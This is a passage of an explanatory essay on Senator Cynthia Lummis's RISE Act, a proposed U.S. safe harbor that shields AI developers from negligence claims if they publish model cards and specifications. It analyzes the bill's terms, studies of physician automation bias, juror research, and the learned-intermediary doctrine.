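# Cynthia Lummis's case for the RISE Act: professional responsibility and innovation

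## What the RISE Act would do and how Lummis has argued for it

The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, is a United States Senate bill that would protect developers of artificial intelligence (AI) from many civil lawsuits over their products' errors if they publish how those products work. The protection would apply when doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals use the products to serve clients. Those professionals would remain responsible to their clients for the result.

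Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the RISE Act (S. 2081) on June 12, 2025. The bill would create a safe harbor, a legal protection from liability for parties that meet stated conditions. How much it would help developers or harm injured clients depends on which lawsuits it would prevent.

### The lawsuits in question

Suppose a hospital doctor asks an AI product what dose of a blood thinner to give a patient with failing kidneys. The product recommends a dose meant for healthy kidneys, the doctor prescribes it without checking, and the patient bleeds and suffers lasting injury.

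The patient can sue the doctor for malpractice. To win, the patient must show that the doctor fell below the standard of care (the level of skill and care the law expects of a professional) and that this caused the injury.

The patient could sue the developer on several grounds. Negligence is failing to take the care a reasonable person would take in the same position. A developer that never tested its dosing product on cases of kidney disease might well be negligent. Recklessness is worse because it means consciously disregarding a serious risk. The developer would be reckless if its own tests had revealed the overdoses and it sold the product anyway without a warning. Strict liability requires no proof of carelessness. If a court treats the software as a product, the patient need only show that it was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

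The RISE Act would bar negligence and strict liability claims against a developer that met its conditions. A patient could still sue the doctor for malpractice or the developer for recklessness. If the patient could prove only ordinary carelessness by the developer, only the doctor would be left to sue.

### What a developer would have to publish

Section 4 of the bill contains the safe harbor, which a wide range of companies could use. The bill defines a "developer" as anyone who builds or modifies an AI product, controls its design, or markets it under their own name, even if another company made the underlying technology. A medical software firm that put its brand on a dosing tool running on another company's language model would count.

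The people using the product must be "learned professionals", which the bill defines as licensed individuals who owe clients a duty of care and exercise independent professional judgment when they use tools. That last element could matter a good deal in the dosing case, where the doctor exercised no judgment. A court could read the definition either as a requirement for each occasion or as a general description of how the profession works. Under the first reading, the doctor would fall outside the definition and the developer would lose its immunity, but under the second the immunity would stand.

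The RISE Act defines "error" as output that is false, misleading or incomplete in a way that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm, or any failure to perform a task that the product is represented as able to perform. Negligence law also depends on what a reasonable person could foresee. The immunity therefore covers the mistakes for which a careless developer would otherwise be liable. Oddly, it may not cover harmful output that no one could have foreseen, because such output may not count as an "error".

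To qualify, a developer must publish two documents before deploying the product and keep both up to date. One is a model card, a technical document on the product's training data, testing methods, performance, intended uses, limitations and safeguards against errors. The developer must write it "as rigorously as or more rigorously than industry peers", which ties the standard to what the rest of the industry does. The bill assigns no agency to review model cards, so a court would presumably decide whether a card was good enough only after someone was hurt and filed a lawsuit.

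The other document is the model specification, which contains the instructions that shape the product's behavior. It includes the system prompt, which the model receives before the user's first question and the user normally never sees. It also includes any "constitution" or similar document the developer used in training, and the guidance given to human raters whose feedback trained the model. In the dosing case, the model card ought to show whether the developer tested the product on patients with kidney disease, and the specification would show whether the system prompt included an instruction to ask about kidney function before recommending a dose.

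Besides publishing the model card and specification, the developer must give professionals clear and conspicuous documentation of the product's known limitations, failure modes and suitable uses. The phrase "prior to deployment" applies only to the first two documents, so the deadline for this documentation is less certain.

None of this is compulsory, so a developer could publish nothing and remain subject to ordinary liability law. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads policy at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes forecasts about AI, sees this as a loophole that would let companies keep their specifications secret in the riskiest situations. His objection carries some weight because he does not oppose the bill. According to VentureBeat (2025), a technology news site, Kokotajlo wrote on X that his team had advised Lummis's office during the drafting and "tentatively" endorsed the bill.

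Developers could also redact parts of the model specification, but not the model card. They could redact only information that would reveal trade secrets unrelated to the product's safety, and they would have to justify each redaction in writing. The bill names no one to receive or check these justifications. Kokotajlo worries that firms would use intellectual property as an excuse to redact too much, and wants them to explain how each redaction serves the public interest, which is a stricter test than the bill's.

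### The limits of the immunity

Even a developer that had published everything would have no protection for recklessness or willful misconduct. To use this exception, the injured patient would need evidence that the developer knew of a serious risk and went ahead anyway. Showing that the developer should have tested on kidney patients would not be enough. Such evidence of knowledge is usually in a company's internal files.

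The rule on updates takes more explaining. A developer has 30 days to revise its documents after it deploys a new version of the product or discovers a new and material failure mode. If it misses that date, it loses its immunity only where the missed update proximately causes a harm that occurs afterwards. (A proximate cause is one close enough to the harm for the law to assign responsibility.)

Suppose the developer learns on March 1 that its product recommends overdoses for patients with kidney disease, and it never publishes the update due by March 31. A patient who suffers an overdose on March 20 cannot rely on the missing update, but could still try to prove recklessness. A patient injured on April 10 can rely on it, but has to show that the update would have made a difference. If the doctor never read the developer's documents, the developer will argue that an update would have changed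 nothing. Developers therefore face less legal risk for neglecting their disclosures when professionals pay less attention to them.

VentureBeat left out this causal condition when it reported that a developer who missed the deadline would lose immunity. Kokotajlo objected that 30 days could be too long in a crisis. Section 4 also gives immunity only to a developer that "continuously maintains" its documents, so a patient's lawyer could argue that an out-of-date model card breaks that condition from the first day. A court would probably resist the argument, since it would leave the 30-day rule with almost no effect.

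Most injury and malpractice suits arise under state law, so the bill would also preempt (override) state-law claims, but only where the developer had earned immunity. This would intrude on the states much less than another proposal before the Senate that month. CryptoRank reported in *Lummis says the RISE Act protects AI developers from liability* (2025) that the House had passed a tax and spending package that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Under the RISE Act, states could still regulate AI, and their courts could still hear negligence suits against any developer that had kept its documents private.

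State law would still govern claims of fraud, knowing misrepresentation, and conduct outside a professional's use of the product. If the developer had advertised the dosing tool as tested on kidney patients, knowing that it was not, the patient could sue over that statement even if the model card was complete. A patient who used the same tool at home without a doctor would keep every ordinary claim. The bill does not cover self-driving cars either, as The Independent noted in *AI companies could soon be protected from most lawsuits*, citing NBC News.

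### What Lummis has said for it

Lummis made nearly all of her recorded arguments for the bill on the day she introduced it. Her office published a press release, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), and she posted a series of messages on X. She appears to have given no floor speech and written no op-ed about the bill. She also did not use a September 2025 hearing on the administration's AI plan to argue for it. The Senate Commerce Committee's record of the hearing, *AI've Got a Plan* (2026), lists her as a member of the subcommittee that held it, but not among the senators present.

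Her own words in the press release amount to four sentences. In them she promises "predictable standards that encourage safer AI development while preserving professional autonomy", and then answers an objection that she evidently expected: "This legislation doesn't create blanket immunity for AI". (The Independent attributed that remark to her office; the press release gives it as a quotation from Lummis.)

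Lummis's denial is correct, because the immunity is conditional, covers only professional use, and does not protect reckless conduct. Her supporting reason is less precise. She says that the bill "requires AI developers to publicly disclose model specifications", but it offers them immunity for doing so and leaves them free to decline. Her office was more precise in the background notes below her statement, which say that developers "may claim" immunity "only if" they publish.

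Lummis also says that "licensed professionals are ultimately responsible for the advice and decisions they make". Her office goes further in the opening paragraph of the press release, describing the bill as clarifying that professionals keep a legal duty to exercise due diligence and verify an AI system's output. Section 4 contains no such duty. Its operative lines all concern developers, and the closest the bill comes to a duty of verification is an introductory finding that professionals have obligations to understand the tools they use. Professionals would remain responsible because the bill leaves existing malpractice law alone, but it would not make them any more responsible than they already are. Whether they can check an AI product's output in practice is a separate question.

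The Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis makes the economic argument mainly in its background notes. It argues that current liability rules hold back innovation by exposing developers to legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly, and that a "patchwork" of state standards discourages investment. The notes contain no figures to support this, and no examples of a lawsuit against a developer or a product that a company withheld for fear of being sued.

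News reports preserve parts of the X thread. CryptoRank quoted its opening, where Lummis called the bill "legislation to protect innovation, empower professionals, and bring real transparency" to AI systems. In CryptoRank's paraphrase, she then argued, much as her office had, that developers face legal risk even when professionals use their tools properly. VentureBeat quoted the end of the thread, which is sharper in tone than anything in the press release. Lummis wrote that "we can’t let labs write the rules in the shadows" and called for public and enforceable standards. That call fits awkwardly with the bill, since developers may ignore its scheme if they accept the ordinary risk of being sued.

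CryptoRank and VentureBeat report Lummis's argument differently. In CryptoRank's account, she argues that if developers are transparent and professionals exercise sound judgment, innovation should not be punished when mistakes happen. In VentureBeat's summary, neither developers nor professionals should suffer for honest mistakes once both have done their part. Only CryptoRank's version matches the bill, which gives a new protection to developers but not to professionals. A careful doctor who makes an honest mistake may well have a good defense to a malpractice suit, but that defense comes from the existing standard of care.

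The bill's seven findings contain the fullest statement of Lummis's reasoning. Congress would adopt these findings by passing the bill, so for now they represent only the sponsor's view. They begin with the rapid spread of AI through healthcare, law and finance. The central claim is that "lack of clarity regarding liability" creates uncertainty, which impedes the responsible use of AI in professional services. Another finding is that the secrecy of many AI systems makes it hard for professionals to judge when to use them and for courts to divide responsibility after an error. According to the findings, clear transparency standards and suitable liability rules would promote responsible innovation.

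The findings do not mention differences between state laws. That complaint appears only in the office's notes, and it is separate from the complaint that liability is unclear, since liability could be unclear within a single state or clear but different in all fifty. Unlike the press release, the findings refer to industry leaders' talk of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, and to systems that may affect "the future of human civilization". These are large concerns for a bill about professional liability, and they are close to those of Kokotajlo's group, though no public account establishes who wrote which passage.

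### Where the bill stands

As of December 2026, the bill appears to still be in the Commerce Committee, where it started. In April 2026, the American Institute of Physics's tracker page, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, showed no cosponsors and no action after introduction. In July, PolicySoup's tracker page, *RISE Act of 2025*, still listed the bill in committee, with no hearings or amendments on record.

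The RISE Act's proposed effective date, December 1, 2025, has passed. If Congress enacted the text unchanged, the immunity would apply retroactively to acts and omissions since then, so any serious attempt to pass the bill would probably begin by setting a new date.

There is very little time for such an attempt, because bills that have not passed lapse when a Congress ends, and the current one ends in January 2027. Lummis leaves the Senate then too. She announced in December 2025 that she would not seek a second term, as Roll Call reported in *Wyoming Sen. Cynthia Lummis will not run for reelection in 2026* (2025), and K2 Radio, a Wyoming station, reported that she would retire from public office when her term ended. Another member would have to reintroduce the RISE Act for the next Congress to consider it.

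## The argument that professionals should answer for their own judgment

Lummis has never explained at length why professionals should be responsible when an AI product misleads them, but the definitions and findings in the bill supply most of the missing steps in the argument.

A client goes to a doctor or a lawyer for judgment. The bill defines a "client" as someone who engages a learned professional, relies on that person's "expertise, judgment, and advice", and has a relationship with them governed by professional standards. The license that allows the professional to sell this judgment also carries a duty of care. The professional decides whether to use an AI product, knows things about the client that the developer cannot know, and can check the output before acting on it. The advice is therefore the professional's own, even if an AI product drafted it. But nobody can sensibly check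 a tool without knowing its weaknesses, so the developer has to disclose them. The bill's fifth finding likewise bases the need for "clear information" on professionals' obligation to understand their tools.

The argument works well for one version of the dosing case, in which the doctor has the patient's kidney results on the chart and the developer knows nothing about the patient. If the developer has warned in its documents that it never tested the product on people with kidney disease, a doctor who prescribes without checking has ignored both the chart and the warning.

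Now suppose the developer never thought about kidney disease and so gave no warning about it. Section 4 requires documentation of "known limitations", and a careless developer may know of very few. A doctor could in principle find the gap by reading about the testing in the model card and noticing which patients were left out, but that is a lot to expect on a hospital ward. The doctor is still at fault for prescribing blindly, but the developer is also at fault for missing the risk, and the argument so far gives no reason to excuse it.

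Tort law often holds two parties responsible for one injury, so the professional's responsibility does not rule out the developer's. To justify immunity, Lummis needs the further premise that an informed professional's judgment supersedes the developer's fault. How plausible that is depends on whether professionals exercise judgment over AI output and how often they catch its errors.

### The independent-judgment clause

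If a doctor approves an output without evaluating it, whether the developer keeps its immunity would depend on how a court reads the independent-judgment clause in the definition of a learned professional. No court has interpreted the clause, and there are decent arguments for both readings.

The wording supports a test for each use because it refers to judgment exercised "when using tools, including artificial intelligence products". The rest of the definition already covers training, licensing and the duty of care, so this clause would add little if it only described how a profession generally works, and courts prefer readings that give every clause some effect. A test for each use also fits the responsibility argument best, because the developer escapes liability on the ground that a professional judged the output, and that reason doesn't apply when nobody did.

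On the other side, the clause appears in a list of lasting traits, such as education and a license. If the drafters had wanted a test for each use, they could have put it among the conditions in section 4, which concern the developer's own conduct. A developer cannot see whether a doctor considered a dose or clicked through without thinking. Immunity that depended on this would be hard to reconcile with the "predictable standards" that Lummis promised, and a judge who gave weight to that aim would probably prefer the general reading.

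The stricter reading would also give the parties strange incentives in court. The patient would want to prove that the doctor accepted the output without thinking, since this would both establish malpractice and remove the developer's protection from liability. The developer would have to argue that the doctor did exercise judgment, but badly. A doctor whose fault was already obvious might even prefer to admit to rubber-stamping, because the admission would bring in a second defendant, probably a richer one. Developers would presumably respond by adding screens on which doctors confirm that they have reviewed the output. These confirmations would serve as evidence of judgment, even though the doctors might exercise little of it.

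### What professional rules already require

Section 4 omits a duty to verify an AI product's output, but that duty exists outside the bill. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024) explains it for lawyers by applying the association's model conduct rules to generative AI. Under the opinion, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of a tool's capabilities and limits, and they must check its output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. They may not delegate work to it that requires their own professional judgment. The opinion is advisory because states adopt and enforce their own conduct rules.

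Courts enforce the duty too. In November 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three attorneys had violated conduct rules over a brief that cited legal authorities invented by AI, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them but spared the local counsel, who had received the filing at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors. A month earlier, a New York federal judge had ordered a lawyer to pay about $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations in that case, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

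Lummis's argument is strongest when a professional can easily check an AI's output. A lawyer can look up a citation in a minute and get a definite answer, so one who doesn't has little excuse. Doctors can seldom check a treatment recommendation so easily.

Doctors face similar expectations. In April 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which represents the bodies that license and discipline American physicians, adopted *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), a policy on how boards should oversee doctors who use AI. According to a summary, *FSMB Recommendations for the Ethical Integration of AI in Healthcare*, physicians are ultimately responsible for harm from their use of AI, must be able to give a rationale for following or departing from its advice, and must offer a reasonable interpretation of its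 output even when the algorithm is a "black box". FSMB (2026) announced a workgroup in May to draft recommendations or model guidelines on AI for the state boards.

The FSMB policy holds doctors responsible even when a hospital or other employer supplies the AI, according to *Medical Board Group Keeps AI Liability Focus On Doctors* (Payne, 2024). This fits poorly with the argument for the RISE Act, because an employed doctor may have had no say in buying the tool. The only remaining reason to hold that doctor solely responsible is the doctor's ability to check the tool's output.

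The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest doctors' organization in the country, also wants physicians in charge, but with conditions. Under policies from June 2026, the AMA will work with developers, regulators and others on standards for validating clinical AI tools, so that physicians get information they can "understand, evaluate, and trust". It will also push for laws requiring such tools to operate at the treating physician's direction and come with "transparent, auditable data" on safety and efficacy, according to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. The RISE Act would give doctors documents from the developer but has no provision for auditing them.

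### How well professionals catch AI errors

Researchers have tested how doctors check AI output more directly than they have tested other professionals. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial conducted in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, tested for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite signs that it is wrong. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

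The physicians with error-free AI advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Using the AI was optional, and about 70% of the participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The comparison group had good advice rather than no advice, so part of the gap may reflect the help that the other physicians missed. A product that was wrong in half of all cases would not stay on the market for long. But the result does not depend on how good ChatGPT-4o was, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves. It is evidence of what happens when a mistake reaches a doctor, and these doctors had more training in AI than the RISE Act would require of anyone.

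Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied an AI assistant that cites its sources. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone, then saw the assistant's answers and the passages it cited. They rated whether each passage supported the assistant's answer, and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones by nearly five to one.

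The problem arose in cases where the physician had been right and the assistant was wrong. When physicians judged that none of the citations supported the assistant's answer, they kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one citation supported it, they did so in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random, so they cannot show that the citations caused physicians to change their answers. Still, the result is awkward for a bill that relies on disclosure, because citations are supposed to help doctors check an answer, and here they seem to have reassured doctors who should have kept doubting it.

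Experience only partly protects professionals from being misled by AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

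Other evidence is more favorable to Lummis's premise. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a crossover trial of an AI model for diagnosing lung tissue. Pathologists became less accurate after seeing the AI's output in only 32 of 5,264 observations, or 0.6%, and 12 of these strictly met the trial's definition of harm from adopting an AI error. That is a very low rate of harm, but the AI was wrong in only 120 observations, so harm occurred in one in ten of the cases where it could have misled them.

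*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which doctors' notes looked much the same whether or not a chatbot had assisted the consultation. This suggests that the doctors were not simply copying the chatbot, but the comparison cannot show how they would have handled a serious error from it.

Together, the experiments support holding professionals to a duty to check, since professionals catch many errors. They give much less support to the premise that checking can replace care by the developer. In the lung trial, the model's low error rate did the most to keep patients safe, and that rate depends mostly on the developer.

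### What jurors do to doctors who disagree with AI

Independent judgment includes the freedom to overrule an AI system, and the threat of a lawsuit may discourage doctors from doing so. Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors in two invented malpractice cases, according to the university's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the description didn't mention AI, half did when an AI system had also missed the bleeding, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it.

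In a follow-up with 282 participants, the team varied how the radiologist read a scan that the AI had flagged. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, nearly 75% of participants found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after. Jurors therefore gave some credit for visible independent work. But Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, thinks radiologists now have strong incentives not to disagree with AI, because a mistaken disagreement "will be used against you".

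The pattern holds beyond radiology, with an exception for nonstandard advice. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, gave American and German participants a case about chemotherapy doses. On a seven-point scale of reasonableness, Americans gave a doctor 5.45 for accepting the AI's advice to use the standard dose and 4.74 for rejecting it. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, they rated accepting and rejecting its advice about equally. German physicians also judged it less reasonable to reject standard-dose advice than to accept it. Participants in all of these studies read short written cases, without the rival experts and group deliberation of a real trial.

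This pressure comes from existing malpractice law, and the RISE Act would not relieve it. Senators Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal addressed it in the U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* (2025), a separate bill to protect health care professionals' independent judgment when they override AI outputs.

However, the disclosures in Lummis's bill might help doctors in court. In the brain-bleed case where both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, support for the patient fell from half to one-third once participants learned the AI's false omission rate (the share of its all-clear results that are wrong). Bernstein thinks people who know that AI makes mistakes also have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it. A model card has to include performance metrics, so a doctor's lawyer could find such figures in a public document instead of getting them from the developer. This may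 be the best practical argument that the bill serves professionals as well as developers, and Lummis has not made it.

### Objections from Ekbia, Abbott and Bullock

Hamid Ekbia, a professor at Syracuse University, objects that the bill puts most of the risk on professionals while requiring little of developers beyond transparency. Lummis's defenders can rightly answer that professionals already carry this risk, since the bill adds nothing to their duties. But this does not fully answer Ekbia's objection, because when two parties have both been careless and the law excuses one, the other is worse off even if its duties have not changed.

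Radiologists disagree about whether they alone should be legally responsible for bad outcomes involving AI. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents expected radiologists to take responsibility, and another 41% favored sharing it with the manufacturer.

Ryan Abbott, a professor of law and health sciences at the University of Surrey, questions whether keeping a human in the loop adds any safety, noting that it sometimes makes results worse. Whether trials support him depends on the comparison. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, in which those with access to a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. In later trials, doctors using AI did better than doctors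 without it, but *AI Consilium* (2026), a review of this research, notes that they did not automatically beat the AI alone.

A defender of the bill can reply that written cases give the AI facts that are already organized, whereas a working doctor has to find them by examining and questioning the patient. Responsibility also has purposes besides accuracy. A patient can question a doctor and complain to a licensing board, which is a reason to keep someone answerable even if a machine would have chosen better. But this supports holding the doctor responsible without explaining why the doctor's presence should excuse the developer. The bill might even reward developers for keeping a professional involved where that person adds mistakes, since a product that dealt with patients directly would have no immunity.

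Justin Bullock of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy advocacy group, warns that model cards without outside audits may give a false sense of security. Outside researchers could test the developer's published claims, and a patient could still sue over a knowing misrepresentation. But neither check helps much if the developer honestly trusts a poor set of tests.

The dermatology experiment gives Bullock's worry some indirect support. Doctors saw the cited passages with the relevant sentences highlighted, and still gave up correct answers when the evidence for a wrong one looked good. Nobody appears to have run a similar experiment with model cards, which are longer and further removed from the decision. Requiring an independent party to repeat the developer's main tests would meet much of the objection and come closer to the auditable data that the AMA wants. It would cost developers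 more than publishing documents, and some might decide that the immunity was no longer worth having.

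## How the argument compares with the learned-intermediary doctrine

Under the learned-intermediary doctrine, a tort rule, a maker of prescription drugs or devices meets its duty to warn by adequately warning the prescriber. Neither the RISE Act nor the press release from Senator Cynthia Lummis's office mentions the doctrine, and Lummis does not appear to have invoked it elsewhere. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) discusses when the doctrine might protect AI developers but does not mention her bill, which was a year old by then.

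Still, both the doctrine and the bill rely on an expert who stands between a company and the person its product might hurt. The bill's term "learned professional" may deliberately echo the doctrine's name, although "learned professions" is also an old name for medicine, law and the clergy. If the bill only extended a settled rule to new products, Lummis would have a strong argument from precedent.

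### Where the doctrine comes from

The phrase "learned intermediary" seems to have first appeared in the Eighth Circuit's *Sterling Drug, Inc. v. Cornish* (1967), which the drug company lost. Maxine Cornish had taken Aralen, an arthritis drug, every day for about four years, and it permanently damaged her retinas. Sterling Drug argued that it had no duty to warn about a reaction that affected only a few unusually sensitive people. Some courts had accepted this argument for ordinary retail products because few buyers know their allergies in advance, so a warning on the package would not help them. The Eighth Circuit rejected it for prescription drugs and treated the doctor's expertise as a reason to require more warnings, since a doctor can watch for early symptoms if the company describes them.

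Sterling had added the risk to its "product card", an information card for doctors, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the new card in August 1960, more than two years before Cornish stopped taking the drug. The company still lost, because the jury could have found that doctors did not regularly consult such cards. Sterling also blamed Cornish's doctors for failing to keep up with the medical literature, but the court held that if the company had not made reasonable efforts to warn them, it was "liable regardless of anything the doctors may or may not have done".

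Later courts turned the idea into a limit on what manufacturers owe patients, and almost all states now apply it, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2018). Under Section 6(d) of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential 1998 summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a manufacturer must reasonably warn health-care providers of foreseeable risks that they are in a position to reduce. If it has reason to know that providers will not be in that position, it must warn the patient directly.

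The usual rationale for the doctrine is that a label can describe a drug's risks only in general, while the prescriber knows the patient's history and can weigh the risks and benefits for that person. This resembles the reasoning behind the RISE Act but supports a narrower conclusion. The doctrine determines whom the manufacturer must warn, and Justice Groban (2024), writing for a unanimous California Supreme Court in *Himes v. Somatics, LLC*, wrote that it "does not create an immunity" from the manufacturer's general duty of care to patients.

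### Where the doctrine stops

The doctrine does not apply when nobody weighs the product's risks for the individual patient. Glynn Davis contracted polio after taking an oral vaccine at a mass immunization clinic in Montana. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc.* (1968), Judge Merrill held for the Ninth Circuit that the manufacturer had to make sure warnings reached the people taking the vaccine, because no doctor was making a decision for each of them. In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), the Fifth Circuit upheld a verdict for a baby in Texas who had received the vaccine from a nurse at a public clinic.

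These cases suggest a sensible way to read the bill's independent-judgment clause. The courts looked at how the clinics actually worked, and it was enough that the manufacturer had reason to know that patients would get the vaccine without a doctor's individual judgment. It did not have to know what each nurse was thinking. A similar rule for AI would remove a developer's immunity when it had reason to know that professionals were approving its output unchecked, for example because its own logs showed doctors accepting nearly every dose within seconds. Section 4 contains no such rule, so a court would have to find one in the definition of a learned professional.

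Advertising to patients can also weaken the doctrine. In *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1999), the maker of Norplant, a contraceptive implant, had marketed it directly to women, and the New Jersey Supreme Court refused to let the company rely on warnings to doctors alone. Few states have followed New Jersey. The RISE Act has no comparable exception, so a developer could advertise its dosing tool to patients and keep its immunity whenever a doctor used the tool, provided the advertisements contained no fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

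Michelle Himes's case concerned causation. She had 26 sessions of electroconvulsive therapy for severe depression and alleged that they caused permanent brain damage and memory loss, risks that the device's maker had not disclosed to her doctor. The doctor testified that he would have recommended the treatment anyway. The company argued that this ended the case, but the court held that a patient can also win by showing that the doctor would have relayed a stronger warning and that a prudent person in the patient's position would then have declined the treatment.

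This would probably help few patients in the dosing case, since doctors seldom ask for consent before they consult software. Groban also left open whether a manufacturer escapes liability if the doctor would never have read the warning. Developers could make that argument about a missed update under the RISE Act.

Alabama's courts offer Lummis better precedents. In *Springhill Hospitals, Inc. v. Larrimore*, Justice See (2008) applied the doctrine to a negligence claim against a defendant that was not a manufacturer. The ruling cut off a hospital's liability for its pharmacist's alleged carelessness and threw out a $4 million verdict. The Supreme Court of Alabama's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023) concerned software for preventing heart disease. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* explains that the developer owed no duty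 of care in reading scans or making diagnoses, because the software license left final responsibility for both with the clinic. But a ruling about who must read scans does not settle whether a developer must test its software adequately.

### The nearest rule outside medicine

For lawyers, engineers and financial advisors, the closest existing rule is the sophisticated-user rule, under which a supplier need not warn trained users about dangers they know or should know. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), the California Supreme Court applied it against an air-conditioning technician who had inhaled toxic gas from heated refrigerant, a hazard trained technicians were expected to understand.

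A related rule sometimes lets a supplier rely on a knowledgeable buyer to pass on warnings. Courts often base these rules on section 388 of the older *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which Alabama's highest court has expressly adopted, according to DRI's *Product Liability Defenses* (2019). Under section 388, a supplier must warn of a danger only if it has no reason to believe users will recognize the danger.

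The sophisticated-user rule would give AI developers modest protection. A developer might not have to tell an engineer that language models make mistakes, because an engineer should already know that. But an engineer has no way of knowing that one model mishandles a particular grade of steel unless the developer discloses it. The rule therefore covers general dangers, while the most harmful flaws in an AI product are likely to be specific and hidden.

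Clients of lawyers and financial advisors face another obstacle because they usually lose money rather than suffer physical injury. When a loss is purely financial, tort law often bars negligence and product claims against a company with which the client has no contract. In those professions, the bill would often block lawsuits that clients could seldom win anyway, so its effects would be greatest in medicine and engineering.

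### The doctrine and the bill side by side

| | Learned-intermediary doctrine | RISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Claims barred | Failure to warn the patient, if the prescriber received an adequate warning | Negligence and strict liability claims over covered errors, if the developer meets the conditions |
| Adequacy of the warning | Covers risks the manufacturer knew or should have known; the FDA reviews drug labels, and courts can still find them inadequate | Covers "known" limitations; the model card must match the rigor of industry peers, and no agency reviews it |
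| Negligent design or testing | The patient can still sue | The patient can sue only if the developer was reckless or committed willful misconduct |
| Professions covered | Doctors and other prescribers | Any licensed profession that fits the definition, such as medicine, law or engineering |

The most important difference is how the two treat negligent design. A chapter in the *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law* (2024) describes a cancer-dosing model that gives a Black patient the wrong dose because its developer trained it mainly on data from White patients. If the label did not mention this, the patient might have a claim for inadequate warning. The patient might also have a design claim, because a developer should not sell such a model at all. Under the learned-intermediary doctrine, an adequate warning to the doctor would defeat only the first claim. Under the RISE Act, a developer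 that met the disclosure conditions would defeat both unless it had been reckless.

The standards for warnings differ too. In California, a manufacturer can be strictly liable for failing to warn of a risk that was "known or knowable" from the best science of the time. The bill requires developers to disclose only "known limitations", so a developer that skipped an ordinary test for overdoses could satisfy the bill but fail California's standard.

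The Alabama Supreme Court ruled that an adequate drug warning may also have to include instructions for reducing the risk, according to Boranian (2022), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend drug companies. The label in that case recommended periodic tests, and the patient argued that this was not enough. Boranian objected that manufacturers have no business telling doctors how to practice medicine. The closest equivalent to such instructions in the RISE Act is the model card's description of "risk mitigations".

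Federal law already gives some manufacturers protection from lawsuits that is much closer to what the bill offers. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court held that patients generally cannot use state tort law to challenge the safety of a medical device that has passed the FDA's premarket approval. This is the agency's strictest review, and it requires the manufacturer to submit scientific evidence that the device is reasonably safe and effective. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had refused the same protection to a device cleared through the 510(k) process, in which the FDA mainly checks whether a device is equivalent to one already on the market.

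Almost all AI devices have gone through the 510(k) process, according to the *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law*, which counted only three with premarket approval. Many other clinical AI tools do not legally count as devices. The RISE Act would therefore give most medical AI developers much of the protection that the Court refused in *Lohr*, in return for published documents instead of proof of safety.

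### A million-dollar injury

Suppose the patient in the dosing case loses $1,000,000. The developer had warned doctors that it never tested the product on people with kidney disease, and it had met all the bill's other conditions. A jury attributes 70% of the fault to the developer's careless testing and 30% to the physician. (A real jury might blame the physician more because of the warning, but fixed percentages make the legal rules easier to compare.)

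Under ordinary tort law, the developer would bear $700,000 and the physician $300,000. The learned-intermediary doctrine would not change this split, because the warning defeats only the failure-to-warn claim, and the jury based the developer's share on careless testing. If failure to warn had been the patient's only claim against the developer, the doctrine would have defeated that claim.

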